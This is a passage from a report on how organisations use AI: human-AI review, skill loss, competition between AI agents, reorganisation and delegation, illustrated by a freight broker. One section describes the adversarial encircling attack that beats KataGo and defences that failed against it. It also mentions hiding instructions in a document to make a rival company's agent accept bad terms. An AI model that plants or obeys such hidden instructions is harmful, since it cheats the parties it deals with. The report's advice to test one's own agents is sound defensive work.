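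Without a time limit, people with the chatbot covered 9.4 categories, such as costs or market size, compared with 4.1 for people without it. The share of their points about matters other than customers rose from 17 to 42 percent. But the number of points they made in each category fell from 2.4 to 1.6. Their forecasts hardly changed, with 66 percent of people with the chatbot correctly picking the bottle, compared with 62 percent of those without it.

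People using the chatbot also reported more information overload, felt less ownership of their lists, and remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. This suggests that the chatbot broadened their lists more than their thinking. A manager could reduce this risk by writing a list first, then asking the AI what is missing, and keeping only the additions that could change the decision.

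The study is weak evidence that chatbots can't improve forecasts. Everyone judged the same pair of companies, so it tested only one forecasting question. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the researchers told it to use only information from the videos. Among people with a time limit, 65 percent chose correctly with the chatbot and 54 percent without it. With groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 25. The experiment also had no AI-only group, so it can't test for synergy.

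### How today's division changes tomorrow's skills

All these experiments take people's abilities as given, but a division of work can change them. Heydari uses the term "adaptive complementarity" for choosing an arrangement with this in mind. An organisation should weigh what an arrangement yields now against its later effect on people's skills and habits, and consider how hard it would be to switch. It can quickly give a task back to its staff, but that doesn't restore skills they have lost. Heydari cites an experiment in which students did better work while they had GPT-4, then did worse without it than students who had never used it. A tutoring version built on the same model largely avoided this loss.

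Falling skills can make a division of work between people and AI look better. Suppose people's score with AI falls from 90 to 85 over a few years, while their score without it falls from 80 to 70. The apparent benefit of the AI grows from 10 points to 15, although the organisation is getting worse results. If the AI alone scores 75 throughout, the combined score stays 10 points above the better of the two working alone, so a test for synergy wouldn't reveal the decline either. The organisation has to track the scores themselves as well as the gaps between them.

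The best large-scale evidence on training with a machine comes from chess. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka studied more than 50,000 players and 1.6 million tournament games between 1970 and 2000. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but spread in the Soviet Union only after 1989, so the researchers could compare players with and without access. Computers improved people's play, especially where human training partners were scarce, but only players weaker than the available computers benefited.

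The one drawback was that players with access to computers became worse at punishing human opponents' blunders, because a machine that doesn't get tired gives little practice at spotting them. A broker that trains its negotiators against an AI agent should therefore have them practise against people too.

Evidence of skill loss at work is weaker than confident claims about it suggest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without the AI, they found a particular kind of growth in 22.4 percent of procedures, down from 28.4 percent before its introduction. But the study included only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of performance did not clearly fall. Research on pilots found that automation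 left their manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Calculators, by contrast, improved school students' mathematics.

If the organisation will need the skill again, either to check the AI or to take over when it fails, regular practice can preserve it with few extra errors. Suppose the broker's AI is right about 90 percent of shipments and its staff about 80 percent. Letting the staff handle one shipment in twenty alone would add about one error in every 200 shipments. Heydari's simulations suggest directing scarce human attention according to how people's and AI's abilities are developing, rather than by a fixed calendar. A simple priority rule kept nearly all the benefit, so an organisation wouldn't need to redesign its procedures every month.

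### Testing the division of work

The best arrangement depends on the model, the people and the job, so each organisation has to test what works for it. The freight broker compared people alone, AI alone and people with AI in its test for shipping rates, and it could adapt that test for its customs predictions.

1. Divide a few hundred new shipments among the three groups at random, and record the time and cost as well as the accuracy.

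2. In the combined group, save the AI's first answer and the final one. When the results arrive, count the errors that people fixed and the correct answers that they spoiled. Fifteen overrides are barely enough to judge a reviewer, since someone whose overrides were really right half the time would still get four or fewer right about 6 percent of the time.

3. Compare the groups separately for types of shipment chosen in advance, such as routine parcels and dangerous goods. If people are better at one type and the AI at another, give each type to the party that handles it better, and test that division on new shipments.

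4. When a new model prompts a repeat of the test, keep the group of people working alone even if they have fallen well behind, because it is the broker's only record of whether its staff are losing the skill.

If the AI does best alone, the broker can stop routine review and give its reviewers the cases where they do help. It might keep them on routine review because their presence is reassuring, but then their work easily becomes a formality.

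It is a bad sign if reviewers approve answers faster than anyone could read them, if results stay the same when a reviewer is away, or if nobody can produce an answer when the system is down. Rare overrides don't prove that this has happened, since an excellent AI system should seldom need overruling. The broker can also add some known errors to the queue, with a safeguard to stop them reaching customers, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they miss nearly all of them, the review is not protecting anyone. If they catch the errors but a manager routinely reverses their decisions, or they have no time to investigate, the problem is their authority or workload rather than their skill.

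There may be legal or moral reasons for a person to keep the final decision, even when this makes decisions somewhat less accurate. The broker should then give that person the power to refuse and few enough cases to examine each one properly.

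## Choosing where and on what terms to compete

Once an organisation knows which work its people still do better than AI, it can adopt the AI, sell something that AI cannot easily supply, or compete with AI at the same task.

The freight broker might do all three in different parts of its business. It could let AI agents quote prices, because customers want quick quotes and few will pay extra for a person to write them. It could also sell help with stranded or dangerous cargo, where a customer may want someone to go to the port and argue their case. And it could keep human planners competing against the route-planning software that other brokers use. That last choice is the hardest to sustain, because the software improves much faster than the planners do.

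The right response also depends on the kind of contest. Adopting similar AI can help a firm compete with a rival broker, but it did little to help Chegg compete with a free substitute.

### What adoption is worth

Suppose the broker spends $20 of staff time on each shipment it prices, and an AI agent can do the same work for $5. While its competitors still spend $20, the broker can keep the $15 difference or use it to undercut them. Once they buy similar agents, competition pushes prices down and customers get most of the saving. On 10,000 shipments a month, a four-month head start is worth about $600,000. The broker should pay no more than that to adopt early, unless the customers it wins in those months stay afterwards. But a broker that never adopts will spend $15 more per shipment than its competitors for as long as it stays in business.

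Barney's theory makes the same prediction about any resource that competitors can buy. According to the review in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, much of the recent research reaches the same conclusion. Lasting advantages seem to depend less on the AI itself than on combining it with things specific to one company, such as its data and routines.

Chess is a useful test case because every player can buy the same engines. In 2023, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch compared ordinary tournaments with ones in which players could use engines. They found that ordinary chess skill no longer explained who won when players had engines. Some players were still consistently better than others because they worked better with the engines. This ability was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill.

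The same may be true of a company's staff. The broker's best negotiator won't necessarily be the best person to supervise negotiating agents, so the broker should try several people in the role before promoting anyone. The many draws in correspondence chess suggest that skill with AI can also lose its value as the AI improves.

### What competitors cannot buy

To look for a lasting advantage, an organisation can imagine that every competitor gets the best AI for free tomorrow. Anything customers would still pay the organisation extra for may be a lasting advantage.

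Private data is the possible advantage that companies cite most readily. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues that AI systems often improve with data and use, which could help the leading companies pull further ahead. This general argument doesn't establish whether a particular company's data is valuable. Chatbots made Chegg's library of answers far less valuable, but the broker's records of which carriers turn up on time will probably hold their value better, since a model can't work them out from public text and a stolen copy would soon be out of date. The broker can test whether the records are an advantage by having the same model choose carriers with and without them and checking whether the records lead to better choices.

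Trust matters most when customers cannot judge quality until it is too late. A customer can compare two brokers' quotes in seconds, but finds out whether a broker takes responsibility for a lost container only after losing one. AI could weaken a trusted broker's advantage by making track records easier to check. If a customer's AI agent can read a thousand past claims before booking, an unknown broker with a good record may be as attractive as a familiar one.

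A licence can keep out even a much better competitor, but only while the law requires it and the competitor cannot get one. A licence holder is safer using that time to build another advantage, especially if regulators are already reviewing the rules.

Cheap AI may make some physical assets more valuable. If planning a shipment costs almost nothing, more companies will plan shipments and need somewhere to store the cargo. The owner of a warehouse beside a crowded port could then charge more. A small fleet of ordinary trucks offers much less protection, because a competitor can buy trucks too.

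Distribution, meaning an established route to customers, protects a broker less when customers use an AI agent that compares every broker for every shipment. A person choosing without one may go back to the same broker out of habit, or because its name comes up first in a search.

The last possible source of advantage is a distinctive way of framing the problem, that is, of deciding what the difficulty is and which solutions to consider. Walton's plan for Walmart was an advantage of this kind. Whether such an advantage would last depends on whether competitors' AI systems would come up with the same idea.

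### What happens if AI chooses everybody's strategy

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* presents a mathematical model of an industry in which every firm delegates its strategy to an AI agent. Each agent has a catalogue of perhaps trillions of possible business models and a list of the results it can record. Each period, it forecasts how the business models would perform, picks the one it expects to be most valuable, and corrects its forecasts when the results arrive.

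The agent gets results only for plans it tries. Suppose the broker's agent expects to earn $3 million a year by charging for each shipment and $2 million by selling annual subscriptions. It charges for each shipment, earns the expected $3 million, and does the same the next year. If subscriptions would have earned $5 million, it won't discover the mistake from its results. An agent may experiment early on, but it stops when another experiment no longer seems worthwhile.

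The model's main result is that the whole industry eventually settles into this pattern, which economists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent predicts the results of its own actions almost perfectly and makes the best choice given its beliefs, though some of its beliefs about untried plans may be wrong. New business models become rare long before the agents have tried everything in their catalogues.

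This doesn't necessarily mean low profits. Firms often do better by avoiding direct imitation, so even identical agents could settle into different and profitable positions. But high profits make the pattern harder to break. Managers can restart the learning by adding a business model that was not in the catalogue, though they have little reason to take that risk while the company is doing well. An outsider with a new idea might therefore find its best opening in an industry where the established firms are profitable.

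The model is less helpful on whether people are better than AI at finding new ideas, because it assumes that people can notice what is missing from the catalogue and that AI cannot. Felin and Csaszar disagree about a similar point. Organisations run entirely by people can also fail to notice what is missing. Repenning and Sterman, whose work the article cites, described managers who invested too little in improving their processes because they learned only from what they were already doing.

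A company can still guard against the trap by asking, whenever its AI rejects a plan, whether the low estimate comes from a trial or a guess. The broker could also reserve one region each year for an untried plan that its AI ranks poorly.

### When the other side has a better agent

If companies let AI agents buy and sell for them, the party with the more capable agent may get better prices. This advantage is called an agent-quality gap. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured such a gap in trades of real goods.

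In December 2025, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The interviews took less than ten minutes, and each employee had $100 to spend. Claude agents then advertised the goods, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without consulting anyone.

The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods. Participants didn't know which market was real, or how the four differed, until they had completed a survey.

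Many items sold in more than one market, so the researchers could compare the prices that different agents got for the same thing. On average, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a gap of around an eighth of the average price of about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. In one case, the same seller and buyer agreed on $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

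The average person in the real market made between five and six deals. At a loss of about $2.50 a deal, a weaker agent would have cost that person roughly $14, in addition to the deals it failed to make. Better bargaining may not explain the whole difference, since the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

People with the weaker agent seemed not to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. They also ranked their overall results from each market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. The ranking is weaker evidence than the fairness scores because, with only 28 people, the true share preferring Opus could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. Some of them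 may have sensed a difference, but they were comparing four sets of results, and a customer in a real market sees only one.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra found in 2025 that people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed, so this result may not hold elsewhere.

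The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. Companies bargaining over large contracts might see a wider gap, or a narrower one if they set strict price limits. Anthropic also sells both models and would benefit if customers paid for the better one. Still, random assignment and real belongings make this much better evidence than a simulation with invented goods.

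### How to detect an agent-quality gap

Project Deal had different agents trade the same items and found a gap between them, and a company can run a similar comparison. Asking managers whether their deals seem fair is unlikely to reveal such a gap.

The freight broker could randomly assign half its purchases of truck space to its present agent and half to the best agent on the market, then compare the rates they get. If rates for similar loads have a standard deviation of 15 percent and one agent gets rates 3 percent better, the broker needs about 400 purchases in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

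Having both agents negotiate simulated deals with the same opponent would be cheaper. The broker should compare their opening offers as well as the final prices. In Project Deal, Opus opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed for it. Haiku opened at $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35.

Neither test can rule out that a carrier has a private agent better than anything on sale. The broker can look for signs of this by comparing what it pays different carriers for similar loads. If one carrier's rates rose relative to the others' after it began using an agent, that agent may be out-negotiating the broker's. The rates might also have risen because the carrier has trucks where they are scarce, so the broker should check whether the difference persists on routes with plenty of trucks. If it does, the broker can buy a better agent or bargain less,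 for example by asking all carriers for sealed bids.

### How the terms decide the winner

Changing the terms can help even when one side is clearly stronger. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, played a best-of-three match against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. The best human players can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, so Shin received a two-stone handicap and more time, which were meant to make the chances roughly equal (Efimenko, 2026, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*).

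Shin had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds a move in overtime. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game heavily but won the second by 4.5 points. He then won the decider by 11.5 points, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

The handicap was worth about 17 or 18.5 points, depending on the report. Shin therefore lost part of this lead even in the games he won, between 12 and 14 points in the second and about 6 or 7 in the third. KataGo was still the better player, but it didn't catch up before those games ended.

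Shin's tactics made it harder for KataGo to catch up. In the second game, he chose a long opening sequence that settled a large area of the board early and left KataGo less room to recover. The third game had no fierce fighting in the middle. A weaker player who is ahead should usually keep the rest of the contest short and simple, because every complicated position gives the stronger player another chance. If they are behind, they need complications, since they would probably lose a quiet game.

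A broker with loyal customers but worse AI than its competitors is in much the same position as Shin. It starts ahead and is likely to lose ground each time a customer asks for new bids. Signing those customers to three-year contracts would give competitors fewer chances to win them and give the broker time to improve.

Three games are too few to show whether the stones or the clocks helped Shin more. His terms also came from organisers who wanted a close match. No competing broker will agree to switch off its AI while the other side thinks, so a business has to look for favourable terms in its contracts, its customers' requirements and its choice of market.

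Engines let professional chess players prepare and memorise openings in great depth, which is one reason for the interest in faster games and in Chess960. Faster games reward quick judgement, and memorised openings are of little use in Chess960 because the pieces on the back row start in one of 960 arrangements. These changes to the terms of competition help players whose strengths matter less when everyone has prepared with the same engines. They would not help a person against an engine, which can calculate from any starting position and does so much faster than a person can.

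The broker could use this idea when customers choose a supplier by written proposal. AI can help every bidder write a good proposal, so customers learn less about the bidders from proposals than they used to. A broker that is good at dealing with delays and breakdowns should suggest a month of trial shipments instead.

### Winning through a flaw

The American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023, according to Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes Shin as the first human to defeat it. Pelrine used a method found by FAR AI, a research organisation in California, which had used an AI program to search for KataGo's blind spots over more than a million games. The method was to slowly build a large loop of stones around one of KataGo's groups while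 distracting it with moves elsewhere, a danger that a human opponent would easily have noticed.

Pelrine thought that an intermediate amateur could learn the method. It is therefore a poor basis for a lasting advantage, because competitors can learn it too. Each use also helps the opponent's developers fix the weakness it exploits.

This flaw proved hard to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training Go programs on hand-made examples of the attack, training them repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same encircling method. A defence could therefore stop a particular attack without removing the underlying weakness. These results are two years old, so they don't show how vulnerable today's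 version of KataGo is.

Anyone who wants to keep profiting from such a weakness therefore has to keep finding new ways to exploit it. If the broker notices that a carrier's agent always lowers its price after a third refusal, it can take the savings but shouldn't sign fixed-price contracts that depend on them. Some tricks, such as hiding instructions in a document to make another company's agent accept bad terms, also carry legal risks and could make customers stop trusting the broker.

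The broker's own agents may have similar flaws. If somebody exploits a flaw, repeating the attack after the repair will show only that this attack no longer works. The broker should also pay testers to look for new ways of causing the same mistake, and have them try again whenever the agent changes.

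## Reorganising an institution around AI

An organisation that has decided where to use AI still has to change how its people work, which usually takes much longer than buying the software. If it skips this, its employees may work faster without improving the organisation's results much.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes Microsoft's trial of Copilot, its AI assistant for email, document and meeting software. Half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms received the assistant. Those who used it in most weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31 percent, and finished documents somewhat faster, but the time they spent in meetings did not change significantly. A worker can decide alone to handle email differently, whereas shortening a weekly meeting takes the agreement of everyone who attends. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), meeting time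 fell significantly in some firms and rose significantly in just as many.

The freight broker probably has many arrangements like that meeting. For example, a quote might need a manager's signature because managers once had to check the arithmetic. An AI agent can write the quote in a minute, but the quote will still wait until the manager is free to sign it, and no employee can remove that requirement on their own.

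### Why a faster step can leave the process slow

Suppose each shipment takes ten hours of work, one step after another, and AI makes six of those hours ten times faster. The six hours shrink to 36 minutes, but the other four remain, so the shipment now takes 4.6 hours. AI has made 60 percent of the process ten times faster, and the whole process only about 2.2 times faster. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

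1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Even if the AI did its part instantly, the process would be only 2.5 times faster. The broker should therefore speed up the other steps next, which take four hours per shipment. Making the AI ten times faster again would save another 32 minutes per shipment, while cutting the time for the other steps by a quarter would save an hour.

Checking the AI's work reduces the gain. If checking took a quarter of the 5.4 hours saved on each shipment, a shipment would need almost six hours, and the process would be only 1.7 times as fast as before.

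The formula gives the time for one shipment, but the number of shipments the broker can complete in a day depends on its slowest step. If the customs team can process 90 shipments a day, the broker can complete at most 90, even if AI prepares quotes for 600, and a long queue will form at customs.

Something similar seems to be happening in science. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*. Those who saved time with AI saved just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that 44 percent said their main bottleneck had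 moved to a later stage, such as running experiments or collecting data. Of those who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of it checking what the AI had produced.

A longer backlog isn't necessarily bad. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a year should do better choosing them from 100 good ideas than from 20, provided it chooses well. The survey did not measure how good the ideas were, though Codreanu said many seemed worth considering (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). About half the scientists also said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which would reduce the benefit of having more ideas.

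These figures are the scientists' own estimates. The survey recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and Google, which sells AI, led the study. Still, the pattern fits what scientists use AI for. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT messages of 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages. Faster reading and writing won't help much in a field where the slow part is growing cells. Fields where scientists can test their ideas on a computer should benefit sooner, because AI can speed up the testing too.

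### What field experiments have found

How much an organisation gains from AI depends heavily on what it was already doing. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments at one large online retailer, with samples from tens of thousands to tens of millions of users or products. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions raised sales by up to 16.3 percent, but shoppers in the comparison group had nobody to ask. AI added only 2 to 3 percent when it improved the existing search engine and product descriptions, and it had no detectable effect on sales when it wrote advertising. The same technical team built all seven systems, so differences in skill between companies cannot explain the different results. A broker that doesn't answer customers at night might therefore gain more from using AI to do so than from improving replies that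 are already good.

Improving one step of a process can also fail to improve the overall result. The Chinese company Alibaba gave randomly chosen customer-service staff an AI assistant that suggested what was wrong and how to fix it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but about as many customers came back with the same problem within three days. The higher ratings have some value because customers care how a company treats them, but a manager who looked only at speed and ratings would have thought the staff were solving more problems.

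The average also does not show that staff who had the best ratings before the experiment got lower ratings with the assistant, and that more of their customers returned. These staff were handling several chats at once, and they spent longer away from each one when they had the assistant. Alibaba might have done better to give the assistant only to the staff it helped.

Companies also have to decide whether AI should change the size of their teams. *The Cybernetic Teammate* studied this in a 2024 experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, who spent a day on real product problems from their own business units. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one person from research and one from the commercial side. About half had an AI tool built on GPT-4. Experts scored the proposals without knowing which had involved AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI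 scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher.

These averages alone don't justify replacing the second person with AI. About 15 percent of pairs with AI produced a proposal ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 8 percent of individuals with AI. That difference could be chance (p = 0.06), but if one outstanding product pays for many mediocre ones, the second person may well be worth the salary.

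The experiment also suggests that choosing among ideas would be the next bottleneck. Everyone wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while participants with AI did so roughly 37 percent of the time. The ideas chosen by participants with AI were still better on average because the AI had improved the ideas so much. But a company that uses AI to generate hundreds of ideas will depend on people who can tell which are good, so it should move some of its staff from writing proposals to judging them.

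These experiments compared people who had AI with people who didn't. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) instead tested whether knowing how to reorganise around AI helps. All 515 startups in the experiment received access to leading models, credit to pay for them and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A randomly chosen group also studied companies that had rebuilt their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

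The startups that had studied these cases found 44 percent more uses for AI, completed 12 percent more tasks and were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high. The largest gains went to the top tenth of firms, so a typical startup should not expect to nearly double its revenue. Some of the firms were also tiny. One successful firm went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. Even so, this is the best evidence that firms given only access to AI and training in how to use it miss much of its value.

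Most of these experiments used AI from 2023 or 2024, which mainly suggested text. Agents can now carry out whole steps, so the gain in any one step may be larger. The steps that AI doesn't speed up then matter more, because they take up a larger share of the total time.

### The productivity J-curve

An established organisation has more old habits to change than a startup, so its results may get worse before they improve. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because a graph of productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point. While a company redesigns its work, its staff spend time learning and testing instead of serving customers, and the benefits come later. Part of the dip can also be an accounting effect, since a better way of working is a valuable asset that doesn't appear in the accounts.

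The usual historical model for reorganising around AI is the electrification of factories, which Narayanan and Kapoor also use. The economic historian Paul David explained in 1990 why electrification took so long. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the machines to them. The machines had to stand within reach of the shafts, which kept turning even when only a few machines were in use. At first, many owners replaced only the engine with a large electric motor, so they still needed the shafts. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and switch off the ones they weren't using.

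Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but David found little effect on the productivity of American manufacturing until the early 1920s. Some of the delay was sensible, because replacing a steam-powered factory that still worked would often have lost money. Offices are easier to rearrange than factories, so forty years is a poor forecast for AI. But organisations may well start as the factories did, by putting the new technology where the old one was and changing nothing else.

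The best evidence of a productivity dip with AI comes from American factories. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to collect data on manufacturers' use of AI in 2017 and 2021. Plants produced 1.33 percent less from the same inputs for each additional standard deviation of AI use. Plants that used AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, which suggests real disruption as well as an accounting effect. A second method, meant to isolate the causal effect, put the loss at about 44 percent, but only for plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had the necessary skills. A loss that large is hard to believe, so this estimate is better evidence that productivity fell than of how much it fell.

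Early adopters later grew faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with roughly 2 percent higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. But this result excludes plants that closed, and the data don't show when each plant adopted AI or when its gains overtook its losses. The study also covers AI that predates today's language models and was used for tasks such as sales forecasting and quality control. Adding a chatbot to an office is probably less disruptive than changing a production line, so the dip there may be shallower.

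Older plants suffered most of the losses. About half of their loss was linked to abandoning management practices that had worked, such as reviewing key figures regularly and tracing problems to their causes. For example, a factory that installs cameras to spot defects might stop holding the meetings where workers explained why the defects occurred. An organisation should keep such routines until it has evidence that the new system does everything they did.

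*AI-Native Firms* compared startups built around AI with other startups of the same age and industry. The AI firms were 25 percent smaller, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 percent lower, yet investors valued the two groups of startups about equally. The comparison doesn't show that an older company would benefit from dismissing its managers, who may maintain useful routines that the AI firms never depended on.

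### How public bodies differ from firms

Public bodies face similar bottlenecks but have less freedom to remove them. The broker can buy an AI agent this week, try it on a few customers and stop serving anyone whose shipments it handles badly. A city's planning department may have to advertise the contract and invite bids, which can take months. The law may specify which official decides an application and require that official to give reasons. The department also has to keep serving difficult applicants, even if AI makes the easy ones cheaper to serve.

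There are good reasons for these rules. Open bidding makes it harder for officials to favour their friends. People who deal with a tax office can't switch to another one, as the broker's unhappy customers can, so they need fair rules and a right of appeal.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple automation rather than AI, shows the risk of removing a slow step without asking what it was for. From 2015, the welfare agency looked for overpaid benefits by dividing people's annual income evenly into fortnights and comparing the result with the income they had reported, so many people with irregular work seemed to owe money. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, which would have looked like a bottleneck on a chart of the process, but under the scheme people had to disprove the debts themselves. The government dropped the method in 2019, conceded in court that it was unlawful,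 and repaid more than A$700 million.

Some delays protect no one. If three departments sign a form only because they once kept separate paper files, the city can abolish two of the signatures. Before it removes a slow step, it should ask who might be harmed and how they could object. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) recommends giving people a way to appeal and override AI-supported decisions, and rehearsing what to do when the AI is unavailable.

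A public body can often speed up the work around a legal decision without changing who makes it. A planning department could use AI to notify applicants within minutes that a document is missing, while the planning officer still makes the decision. The contract for an AI system should specify the required result and allow the supplier to replace the model after new tests, because a model chosen at the start of a long purchasing process may be out of date by the end.

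Equal treatment also means that a public body testing AI needs a good reason to give some residents a slower service than others. Introducing the system one district at a time, in random order, is easier to defend because everyone gets it eventually, and it still allows a fair comparison. The department should compare waiting times and errors for different groups of applicants, because a better average could hide longer waits for people with unusual cases.

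A public body may have to reorganise even if it buys no AI. If residents use chatbots to write planning applications and objections, its planning department will receive more of both, and officers will have to read them.

### Reorganising in order

The broker can plan its own reorganisation in four steps.

1. Map the process. The broker should follow about 50 real shipments from the first enquiry to the paid invoice, and record both the working time and the waiting time at each stage. The official procedure is a poor substitute, because staff may have stopped following it years ago.

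2. Find the next bottleneck. Before it buys anything, the broker should work out where shipments would pile up if AI sped up the step it has in mind.

3. Move staff there. They need training before the AI arrives, or the queue will form while they are still learning.

4. Measure final output. For the broker, this means shipments delivered on time, the cost of each one, and how often customers come back with the same problem. The number of quotes written or hours saved is useful only for explaining a change in those results.

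The broker in the example below has 36 staff. Each cell shows how many people work on a step and how many shipments they can handle a day.

| Step | Before AI | AI for quoting | After moving six people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting | 10 people, 60 shipments | 10 people, 600 shipments | 4 people, 240 shipments |
| Booking carriers | 8 people, 80 shipments | 8 people, 80 shipments | 12 people, 120 shipments |
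| Customs paperwork | 6 people, 90 shipments | 6 people, 90 shipments | 8 people, 120 shipments |
| Solving delivery problems | 12 people, 120 shipments | 12 people, 120 shipments | 12 people, 120 shipments |
| Completed shipments | 60 | 80 | 120 |

Making quoting ten times faster raises output by only a third. Moving six people out of quoting raises it by another half without further spending on AI. The example assumes that they become as good at their new jobs as their new colleagues, which could take months, and that the broker can find customers for 120 shipments a day. If it can't, sales becomes the bottleneck. The four people who remain in quoting should price some shipments by hand, so that somebody can still check the AI.

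### Telling a dip from a failure

The clearest warning sign is that AI use rises while results stay flat. Staff may use the system every day and report hours saved, while the broker delivers no more shipments and spends no less on each. The saved time may have gone into checking, meetings or producing more work than the next team can handle, in which case that team's backlog will be growing. It is also a bad sign if departments claim far more in total savings than any fall in the company's costs, or if the old process is still running alongside the new one long after it should have ended.

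The J-curve makes these signs harder to interpret, because a successful reorganisation can also produce flat or falling results at first. Managers can also use it to excuse any failure by saying that the gains are still to come. The broker can guard against this by reorganising one office first and writing down in advance what should improve and by when. The office's output may dip, but errors and delays should fall as its staff learn the new process. If errors and delays are no lower after six months than in offices that haven't changed, the broker should find out why before it reorganises another.

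An institution can also reorganise too early. Suppose the change costs the broker $100,000 a month in lost profit for a year, then adds $150,000 a month. The broker breaks even after 20 months. If a new model makes the design obsolete after 18 months, the broker will still be $300,000 short when it has to start again. This could easily happen at the current pace of AI development. But waiting is also risky, because a competitor that starts now may be past its period of lower profit before the broker begins.

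The broker can start now on changes that will be useful whichever model it ends up with, such as mapping the process, abolishing pointless signatures and training quoting staff to do customs work. The broker should be slower to build a department around correcting one model's mistakes, since the next model may make different ones.

Dismissals are among the hardest changes to reverse. A broker that dismissed six of its quoting staff as soon as the AI arrived would save their salaries, but it would still handle only 80 shipments a day until it hired and trained other people for booking and customs.

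## Deciding what to delegate and how fast to act

A company that has reorganised around AI still has to decide how much authority to give it. Delegation means letting an AI system decide or act, rather than only advise. The freight broker might welcome an agent that suggests prices but hesitate to let it change them at three in the morning.

### Four levels of authority

*Can AI Do Strategy?* describes a "delegation ladder" of four levels of authority that follow a human strategist's career from junior analyst to chief executive.

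| Level | What the AI may do | Example at the freight broker |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Gather and summarise information | Reports competitors' price changes each morning |
| Recommender | Propose options for a problem that people have defined | Suggests three responses to a competitor's price cut |
| Bounded operator | Make recurring decisions within fixed limits | Changes prices by up to 5 percent a day |
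| Executive | Propose or make major commitments | Arranges the purchase of another broker |

At the first two levels, an AI system only advises, so delegation begins with the bounded operator. The levels measure authority, whereas the causal ladder sorts strategy work by the reasoning it requires. An AI system can have a lot of authority over a task that needs little understanding. In financial trading, for example, competition pushed firms to hand decisions to programs once results showed that the programs traded better, without requiring proof that they understood markets.

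The essay predicts that delegation will depend on four conditions. People must be able to score the AI's decisions credibly and often. Limits, or the ability to reverse a decision, must cap losses. Someone must be able to state the objective, and someone must be accountable for the results.

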